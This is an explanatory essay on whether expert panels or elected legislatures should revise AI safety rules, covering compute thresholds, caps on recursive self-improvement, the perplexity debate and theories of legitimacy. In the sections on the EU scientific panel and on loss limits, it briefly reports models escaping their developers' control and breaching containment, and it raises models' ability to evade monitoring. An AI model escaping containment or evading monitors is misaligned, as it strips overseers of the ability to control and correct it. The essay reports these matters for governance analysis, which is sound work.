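# Who should have the power to revise AI safety rules: expert bodies or democratic bodies

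## What it means to hold the power to revise an AI safety rule

An AI safety rule is a binding requirement on AI developers, meant to prevent serious harm. Such rules are recent. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful models. The technology changes faster than most laws, so the rules need revising. A body with the power to revise a rule can usually also weaken or repeal it. Scientists, civil servants, elected politicians and ordinary residents all have some claim to that power.

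Under the EU's AI Act, one number can determine whether a developer takes on extra duties. These duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any general-purpose model (one able to do many kinds of task) whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals; the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the formal definition. The Commission, the EU's executive, may change the threshold by delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law under a revocable grant of power. A scientific panel may alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold, but it cannot change the threshold itself.

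Lawmakers use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a proxy for danger because nobody can tell how dangerous a model is from its design. A recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes compute as only one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do. Developers can estimate it before training starts, which makes it practical to use. But the proxy becomes less accurate over time. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, so capable models can fall below the threshold, while cheaper hardware pushes ordinary models above it.

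The same drift affects the term "frontier model", which means one of the most capable models at a given time. California's legislators defined it as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, traces the high American thresholds to a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Thresholds can also be based on money rather than compute. Under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, as the Foundation for American Innovation describes it, the strictest duties fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years.

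### The layers of a rule

A safety rule has six layers, and changing any of them can loosen the rule (require less of developers) or tighten it (require more). People argue about the threshold, one of the six, because it is a number.

The top layer of a safety rule is its purpose, the kind of harm lawmakers want to prevent. The next is acceptable risk, the probability and size of harm they will tolerate. The American state bills that CSIS compared all define catastrophe by large losses, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm. The American thresholds specify the size of harm but little about its probability. In California's law, the risk need only be "foreseeable and material", and according to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for what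 developers disclose about managing it. Companies therefore make much of the decision about acceptable risk, and anyone who can only amend the threshold cannot change that part.

Every framework CSIS examined includes four duties for developers: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess a model's dangers, and reduce them. Illinois also requires outside evaluation, which California leaves optional, so two laws with much the same purpose can require quite different amounts of proof.

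The power to revise a rule can include changing its threshold or its test method, which determines whether a model has crossed the threshold or a developer has met its obligations. The test method gets little attention but can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model to just under the compute limit and then uses much more compute to fine-tune it, which means training it further. If the fine-tuning counts toward the limit, as it does in California, the rule covers the model. If an official excludes fine-tuning from the count, the rule no longer covers it, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

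The last layer is the procedure for changing all the others. Control of this layer matters most, because a body that can rewrite the procedure can give itself control of the others. Power can also shift in small steps. When EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, they added two provisions to the list of matters on which the Commission may adopt delegated acts, according to the European Commission's *Article 97* page.

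An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) examines an argument by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer and concludes that legislatures are best placed to settle the values behind a regulatory scheme, and a specialist agency to write its detailed standards. This division is a sensible starting point, but the detailed standards also involve value choices. For example, raising a threshold looks like a technical correction, but it also decides which models can reach the public without being examined.

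### The parts of amendment power

Amendment power is the authority to change or repeal a safety rule. Several bodies often share it, because it divides into the powers to propose, advise, decide, veto and suspend.

A body that proposes changes controls the agenda, because it can prevent a decision on a change by not drafting it. When the European Commission prepares a delegated act, the European Parliament can accept or block the text but cannot change the numbers in it. The power to advise is formally weaker. California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the state's law every year, according to the California Governor's Office (2025), but the legislature can ignore them. An adviser can make its recommendations harder to ignore by publishing them.

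Unlike the power to decide, a veto can stop a proposal but cannot make it law, so it always favours the existing rule. It can block an urgent tightening as well as the reckless loosening that its supporters tend to picture.

Suspending a safety rule means setting it aside immediately, for a limited time, without going through the ordinary procedure. This power is easily confused with emergency power over developers. *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Such an order stops a company but leaves the rules unchanged, whereas suspending a rule frees every company subject to it. Because the two powers carry opposite dangers, a body that should have one should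 not necessarily have both.

The power to revise a rule also depends on what happens if nobody acts. Most laws stay in force, but a law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Inaction can also allow a change. A delegated act takes effect if neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. The Commission's power to adopt such acts renews every five years unless one of them objects. A company that wants to be rid of a permanent rule therefore has to win a vote to repeal it, but if the rule has a sunset clause, the company only has to keep lawmakers from voting to renew it.

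### Enforcement, interpretation and exemption

Officials can change a rule's effect without amending its text, through the way they enforce it. Enforcement means applying a rule to a particular developer through investigations, lawsuits and fines. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, so the law would lose most of its force if the attorney general never sued.

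Whoever interprets a rule decides what its words mean. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model vaguely, and in 2025 the Commission issued guidelines interpreting the definition to start at roughly 10^23 operations of training compute. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reported this in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The figure works much like a threshold, and the Commission set it without a delegated act.

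An exemption removes some developers or products from a rule that otherwise stands. Under the Council of the EU's text of the Digital Omnibus, the package with which EU legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, the Commission may limit certain requirements for products that other EU legislation already covers, provided that legislation gives equivalent protection. Equivalence is a matter of judgement, so whoever judges it has something close to the power to amend the rules for those products. The Commission can also do the opposite and designate a single model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk.

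These three powers limit what any allocation of amendment power can achieve. A legislature that keeps strict control of a rule's text but lets an agency interpret it unsupervised has little control over the rule.

### Why the choice of holder matters

A rule that anyone can change gives little protection, because the people it constrains will eventually find someone willing to change it. American federal policy shows how quickly a position can change when it rests on presidential action alone and needs no approval from Congress. CSIS describes the Trump administration as departing sharply from the risk-focused approach of Biden's order. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, the same administration briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release. An order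 in June made such review voluntary.

If nobody can change a rule, its mistakes stay in place, and the same is true of a ban on making rules. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. If it had passed, states would have been bound until the mid-2030s by Congress's 2025 view of AI risk.

Between these extremes there are five main candidates. A scientific panel consists of people chosen for their expertise, and it usually advises rather than decides. A regulator is a public agency that makes or enforces rules under powers granted by a legislature. A legislature is the elected body that enacts general laws. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lottery to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. France convened one of 150 people in 2019 to propose climate policy (Ter-Minassian 2025, *Democratizing AI Governance*). Under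 a multi-key arrangement, a change takes effect only if several independent bodies approve it. Courts are not on the list because, as the IEET essay points out, they act after a dispute has arisen and one case at a time, though they can interpret a rule.

The candidates for this power differ on four criteria. Technical competence is the ability to understand what a change would do. Legitimacy is the right to make rules that others have reason to accept, though people may trust an unaccountable body and believe it has this right when it does not. Speed is how quickly a body can change a rule after noticing a problem. Resistance to capture is the ability to stop a particular group from steering the body away from its public purpose and towards that group's interest. The criteria conflict. Ter-Minassian, for example, favours combining experts with public participation but concedes that AI development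 consistently outpaces democratic decision-making.

### Two test proposals

Two hypothetical proposals, both of which loosen a safety rule, illustrate the comparison. Proposal A raises the rule's compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, so the rule would no longer cover models trained with an amount of compute between those figures. Supporters would say that the frontier has advanced and that the old threshold burdens companies well behind it. Opponents would answer that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous, a possibility that California's legislators acknowledged when they wrote that smaller developers' models might one day need a separate law. Researchers can address much of this dispute by testing what the models between the two thresholds can do, but they cannot measure how much remaining risk the public should accept.

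Suppose a rule limits the share of its compute that a developer may devote to AI systems that carry out AI research, and Proposal B doubles that limit. The worry behind the rule goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). This process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones.

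Recursive self-improvement is hard to cap because it has no obvious starting point. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a spectrum in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. At one end, AI models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, also discusses how hard it is to separate routine development from recursive self-improvement. Companies are already partway along the spectrum. Salvaggio notes that by May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written 80% of the code that the company merged into its software.

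Politicians and companies have put forward several versions of such a cap, and each gives a different body the power to change it. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the congressman Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation with a speed limit on self-improvement, preferably a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), but a company can drop a voluntary rule whenever it likes. The closest match to Proposal B is a California bill of December 7, 2026,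 which would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on self-improvement. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the cap every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), so a change like Proposal B could go through four times a year without a vote in the legislature.

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. These medians come from very wide distributions and assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Taken at face value, they imply that shortening the wait from 60 to 90 days to 14 days would remove most of the delay.

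Even people who accept the estimates can disagree about what to do. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, because Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. They disagree partly about how hard the safety problem is, and partly about how much risk is worth taking for AI's benefits and for staying ahead of authoritarian states. A panel of scientists could help judge how hard the problem is if it could see the evidence, but that access is not assured. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated with substantial uncertainty that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of a marked acceleration in Anthropic's progress, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

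## Technical competence and the case for scientific panels

Anyone who revises an AI safety rule without understanding the technology may change something quite different from what they meant to change. That is the main reason for giving amendment power to scientists. The argument has four premises:

1. Whether a revision is wise depends on technical facts.
2. Some people know these facts much better than everyone else.
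3. Other people can tell who the experts are.
4. The experts will use their knowledge for the public's benefit.

The argument for scientific panels is that experts should decide because they know best. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who called rule by the specially knowledgeable "guardianship", rejected the step from knowing best to having the right to decide. Whether that step is justified matters only if experts do know best.

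A disclosure in December 2026 supports the premise about technical facts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Proposal A's new threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt most of those models, so it would relieve a company at the frontier as well as those well behind it. A legislator who didn't know the figure could easily vote for Proposal A by mistake. Outside experts could have made the same mistake, because their estimates of Anthropic's compute had been far too high.

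### How much evidence is enough

Technical facts matter, but they don't settle whether to revise a rule by themselves. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in his 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgment. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We would want much better evidence about the drug because a mistake could kill someone.

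The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others act on them. Rudner had already answered this objection by arguing that stating a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what that probability is.

Heather Douglas revived the debate in 2000 as a question of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She showed how early value judgements enter research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. Somebody had to decide how to classify the borderline slides. Counting them as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous and favours strict regulation, while leaving them out favours the industry.

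Proposal A raises the same difficulty. Suppose a scientific panel tests 20 models, a representative sample of those between the old threshold and the new one, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and finds that none has it. If a share *u* of all such models had the ability, the chance of finding none in 20 tests would be (1 − *u*)^20. The panel can therefore rule out large values of *u*, but the cutoff depends on the confidence it demands. From the same 20 tests, it can correctly say with 80% confidence that fewer than about 8% of the models have the ability, with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% do, or with 99% confidence that fewer than about 21% do.

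A panel that reports the 80% figure will make Proposal A look safer than a panel that reports the 99% figure. Statistics can't determine which figure to report, because the choice depends on how bad it is to exempt models that turn out to be dangerous compared with burdening companies needlessly.

Suppose the rule costs companies $50 million a year and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 billion, the damage threshold in the American state bills. Loosening it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is below 5%, since 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. Someone who also counts the deaths and puts the loss at $10 billion would loosen the rule only if the chance were below 0.5%. Testing models helps to estimate the chance, but not to decide whether to value the loss at $1 billion or $10 billion.

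Some AI safety test results are borderline. A model might give correct instructions for half of a dangerous procedure, or refuse a direct request but comply when a tester rewords it. The panel has to decide whether such a model counts as dangerous and how many hours testers should spend trying to elicit dangerous answers.

Expertise is still useful despite inductive risk. McCandlish's figure would change many people's view of Proposal A, however bad they think a catastrophe would be. When the evidence strongly supports one side, people with very different values reach the same decision, and that decision depends almost entirely on the panel's knowledge. Value judgements matter most when the evidence is thin, as it usually is for models that nobody has built yet.

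### How well experts forecast AI

People who set safety rules must predict what models will be able to do before the next revision. Forecasting is therefore a fair test of whether some people know much better than others, and whether they can be identified in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 contest between 89 subject experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. They forecast catastrophic risks and related developments over four months and four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

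The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts on the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Experts and superforecasters also both underestimated AI progress.

The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Experts had given the scores that models reached probabilities of about 21% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 44% on QuALITY, while superforecasters had given them about 9%, 7% and 20%.

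These results support the premise that some people know more, since both groups beat the public. They give less support to the premise that others can identify the experts. The people with strong general records were not the best forecasters of AI, and those with subject knowledge were only less wrong. The errors also ran in one direction, toward underestimating progress, so averaging a panel's opinions would not have cancelled them. A panel that underestimates progress will tighten rules too late. However, the tournament's 38 near-term questions can't establish who is right about the chance of a catastrophe.

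In 2026, forecasters were still bringing forward their dates for advanced AI. In November the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, published a *Q3.5 Timelines Update* whose authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest dates had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Good forecasters change their minds when evidence arrives, but a rule that suited the old forecasts may not suit the new ones, so a panel has to revisit its advice often.

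Even the current pace of AI research is hard to measure. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that METR estimated the pace of Anthropic's research had doubled by October 2026, but that the true figure could be anywhere from a 30% increase to a tripling. Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A panel judging Proposal B would need similar figures.

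### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about how to measure AI progress in order to limit it. Both had data that few outsiders had seen, so their disagreement is a good test of how far expertise alone can settle a question about rules.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To calculate perplexity, researchers average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a long text, reverse the sign, and raise *e* to the result. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is also called pretraining loss, after pretraining,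 the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He proposes that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

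Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute as a basis for limits, because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Pachocki published scores for 13 OpenAI models, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Compute figures alone might not have shown this acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it measured on a small amount of data. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that this explains the pattern.

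On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They left it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

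The reply came from Anthropic's chief science officer on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines results from many tests. Faisal gives the figures:

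| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. They could adjust training to make the loss figure worse while keeping the model as strong, giving up almost nothing. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese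 news report on the reply.

Independent evidence supports a position between the two. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 publicly released reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall, or 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the pattern also holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The study does not address cheating, but Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity no matter how capable it is.

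The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had always meant to use other measurements alongside loss, and Kaplan wants to track loss together with general capability after training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise thinks AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

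More data would narrow the remaining technical dispute, but it would not settle whether halving the speed of progress is enough, or whether holding back GPT-4.5 needlessly is worse than letting o3 through. Somebody also has to decide which score is too dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development whom thezvi quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

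Both chief scientists work for companies that the limit would apply to. Each company also measures loss on its own data in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the loss curves but not their heights. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors inside the laboratories to check figures. An independent panel would need similar access to do more than choose between the two companies' accounts.

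### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act set up a panel of independent scientists to help enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Like the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, it only advises. The Commission invited applications between June and September 2025 and appointed 60 experts on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms.

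The panel must include at least one expert from every EU country and no more than three from any country, and at least 80% must come from the EU and its partners in EFTA and the European Economic Area. Between equally qualified candidates, the European Commission preferred the under-represented gender. The Commission therefore did not choose the 60 members on expertise alone, although a spread of nationalities may make governments more willing to trust the panel.

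Candidates needed up-to-date expertise and no conflicts of interest with AI providers. Members sit in a personal capacity, may not take instructions from anyone, and publish declarations of interest. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, must manage any conflicts. Most members work in universities. These safeguards address experts' ties to industry, but honest experts may still be more or less willing than the public to accept a risk, and so may not serve the public's priorities.

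The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority of members must approve the alert, which must state the relevant facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request changes. It may also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack.

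When the scientific panel issues an alert, Article 90 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, but not to act on the alert. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse the request.

The panel spent most of its first months on recent incidents in which models had escaped their developers' control. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting on these incidents, recursive self-improvement, and the difficulty of monitoring new models. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result, according to the European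 Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

That meeting, on November 23, was the members' first in person, nearly six months after the panel was appointed. The AI Office briefed them on its first enforcement actions, and they discussed the still unsettled scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

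The panel needs accurate information to give good advice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute figures. McCandlish's disclosure makes that request look reasonable, since a compute threshold is of little use if regulators learn the true numbers from a social media post.

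### The case that remains for panels

Defenders of panels can accept much of this and still recommend them. Their main reply is that critics compare experts with a perfect decision-maker, when the real alternative is legislators and officials, who also have to decide how much evidence is enough but understand less about what the tests measured. In the forecasting tournament, experts underestimated AI progress but still did much better than educated members of the public. Without a panel, the Commission would depend more on scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the most but also have the most at stake.

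This reply succeeds on competence, but it does not show that experts are better at weighing harms, which the tournament did not test. It also leaves open how to choose the experts. The EU's criteria cover knowledge, independence, impartiality and diligence, but not a record of accurate prediction. Since superforecasters matched subject experts overall but did worse than them on AI, a panel would probably gain by including some of each. It would probably also gain by publishing numerical forecasts that others can score later, to identify which members are reliable.

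The other reply is that an advisory panel leaves the value choices to others, but that depends on how it writes its advice. If it recommends raising the threshold to 10^26, it has already decided how much risk is tolerable, and a minister who lacks the expertise to question the recommendation will probably follow it. The panel could instead list the models the rule would no longer cover, estimate the chance that one of them is dangerous at several levels of confidence, and state how the answer changes with the weight given to avoiding a catastrophe. It would also need to explain how it treated borderline test results, because those choices shape the estimates before any official sees them. Such advice is longer and harder to use, and a government in a hurry may prefer a single number.

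Even when a scientific panel is careful not to make value choices itself, those choices are left to whoever receives its advice. In the EU, that is mainly the Commission, whose members are not directly elected.

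## Legitimacy and the case for legislatures

Somebody has to make the value choices that scientific advice leaves open, and in a democracy the obvious candidate is the legislature. Its members seldom understand AI as well as specialists do, but they can claim that they have the right to make these choices and the specialists do not. Whether that claim is sound depends on what gives any body the right to make rules for other people.

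### Two meanings and three sources

Philosophers mostly use "legitimacy" to mean the right to rule. Social scientists, following the sociologist Max Weber, more often use it to mean people's belief that a body has that right. A fairly elected parliament can lose the public's confidence after a few scandals and still have the right. Belief matters in practice because companies and citizens obey more readily when they think a body is entitled to command them. But Anthropic would not have the right to write the rules for AI even if 90% of people told a pollster that it should.

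Philosophers disagree about where the right to govern comes from. John Locke based it on consent, but hardly anyone has consented to their government. David Hume compared the claim that people consent by staying in a country to the claim that a man carried aboard a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by not jumping overboard. Consent is also a weak basis for AI rules. A company that chooses to do business in California arguably accepts the state's rules, but the people who might die in an AI accident never agreed to the rules or the risk.

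Joseph Raz argued that a body has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its orders than by judging for yourself. This account suits scientific panels well, since a small developer that wants to avoid catastrophe will probably do better by following a competent panel's testing rules than by inventing its own. But the account needs some agreement on what counts as acting better, and people who disagree about Proposal A, which would raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, often disagree about that too.

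The remaining source of legitimacy is fair procedure. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron defends legislatures on the ground that when people disagree in good faith about what is right, a majority vote gives each person's view equal weight. Someone who thinks Proposal A reckless can still have a reason to accept it if elected members debated it in public and voted. They would not have that reason if a committee of experts had settled the matter among themselves, however good the committee.

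### Dahl on nuclear weapons

Robert Dahl developed his objection to guardianship, discussed earlier in connection with scientific panels, in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy Versus Guardianship* (1985). He chose a case that looks bad for democracy because the stakes are extremely high, the knowledge is specialised and partly secret, and by the 1980s a small group of officials and strategists had made most of the important decisions with little public say.

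Defenders of guardianship point out that nobody elects a surgeon or a pilot. Dahl replied that rulers need more than technical skill, because they must also understand which ends are worth pursuing and be disposed to pursue them for everyone's good. An engineer can know exactly how accurate a warhead is without having any special insight into how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill for its own security. Even on a plane, the passengers choose the destination that the pilot knows how to reach. Dahl also doubted that nuclear strategists' technical knowledge was as solid as they supposed, because it rested on guesses about how leaders would behave in a kind of war that nobody had ever fought. Anyone estimating the effects of AI systems that nobody has built yet is in a similar position.

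Dahl's argument for democratic control is in one respect harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. Governments owned the warheads, so a public that could control its officials could control the weapons. Private companies build AI models and hold most of the evidence about them, so a legislature has to get information from the companies before it can make good decisions.

Dahl thought elected bodies could leave some decisions to others. In his later work he accepted that a people may delegate decisions as long as it can take back the power to make them.

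### The democratic argument and its critics

Applied to AI safety rules, Dahl's reasoning gives an argument with three premises:

1. People exposed to a risk have an equal claim to decide whether to run it.
2. How much risk is acceptable is a question of value, on which nobody has special authority.
3. Elected bodies answer to the people exposed.

If all the premises of this argument hold, a legislature has a better right than an expert panel to decide how much risk a rule allows. The argument doesn't cover purely technical corrections, such as fixing a test that gives false readings.

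The premise about value is the strongest of the three. Scientists have to make value judgements in their work because of inductive risk. Some philosophers believe in moral expertise. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people with ethical training, time to think and the relevant facts are likely to reach sounder moral conclusions than others. Even if Singer is right, a government would have to identify the moral experts, and people who disagree about acceptable risk will also disagree about who the experts are.

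In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund turned this difficulty into a general objection. He named the expert/boss fallacy, the assumption that knowing better gives a person authority over others. A doctor may know what you should eat, but that does not entitle the doctor to force you to eat it. Estlund holds that the justification for coercing people has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among them. He thinks any list of the politically wise would fail this test, because someone could always reasonably object that the educated people on it share biases that nobody has found a way to correct.

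Estlund argues that democratic procedures have authority because they tend to do better than chance and because no better procedure would be acceptable to everyone. Fairness alone is not enough, since a coin toss also treats everyone equally and nobody thinks parliaments should decide that way. On his view, a legislature that ignored all technical advice on Proposal A, and so did no better than a coin toss, would lose much of its claim to authority.

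Jason Brennan pressed this weakness in *Against Democracy* (2016). He imagines a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. The defendant has a right not to suffer the verdict, even though the court selected the jurors fairly. Brennan thinks citizens have the same right against high-stakes political decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He accepts Estlund's point that competence alone gives no one the right to rule, but argues that incompetence can disqualify people from ruling. His alternatives to equal voting, which he calls "epistocracy", using Estlund's word, include extra votes for people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, and a council of the knowledgeable that could veto laws but not make them.

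Such a council could block Proposal A if legislators had misunderstood it, but it could not make a legislature tighten an outdated rule. Somebody would also have to write the entrance test. The most persuasive part of Brennan's case does not depend on the council. If people have a right to competent decisions, a legislature owes them a process that gives its members the evidence and time to consider it before they vote. Legislatures vary widely in how well they do this, and California's has not always done it well.

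### People who have no vote

The premise that everyone exposed to AI's risks has an equal claim to a say in the rules supports a wider electorate than defenders of national or state legislatures usually want. A model developed in San Francisco can harm people in Lagos, but only about 39 million of the world's 8 billion people live in California, and only some of them vote there. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it, nearly everyone should have a say in nearly everything.

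One reply is to restrict the claim to people whom a law coerces. California's law coerces a handful of developers, nearly all of which can influence the state's politics. But restricting the claim this way drops the reason for caring about exposure, which was that people should have a say in whether they run a risk of death.

Scientific panels do not solve the problem either, since the people of Lagos did not choose the panel. So the objection barely changes the comparison between a legislature and a panel in the same jurisdiction. It does weaken any legislature's claim to have the final say over foreigners. That matters most when a legislature loosens a rule, because local companies gain much of the benefit while the risk spreads everywhere. Foreigners also lose something if a rule holds back a useful medicine, but they can usually survive the delay.

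Future people cannot vote, and a catastrophe could prevent them from existing. Politicians who face an election every two or four years have little reason to think about them. Some countries have appointed a representative for future people, though in Israel and Wales current voters kept control over the office. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 who could comment on bills, but it let the office lapse after one term. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot overturn a decision.

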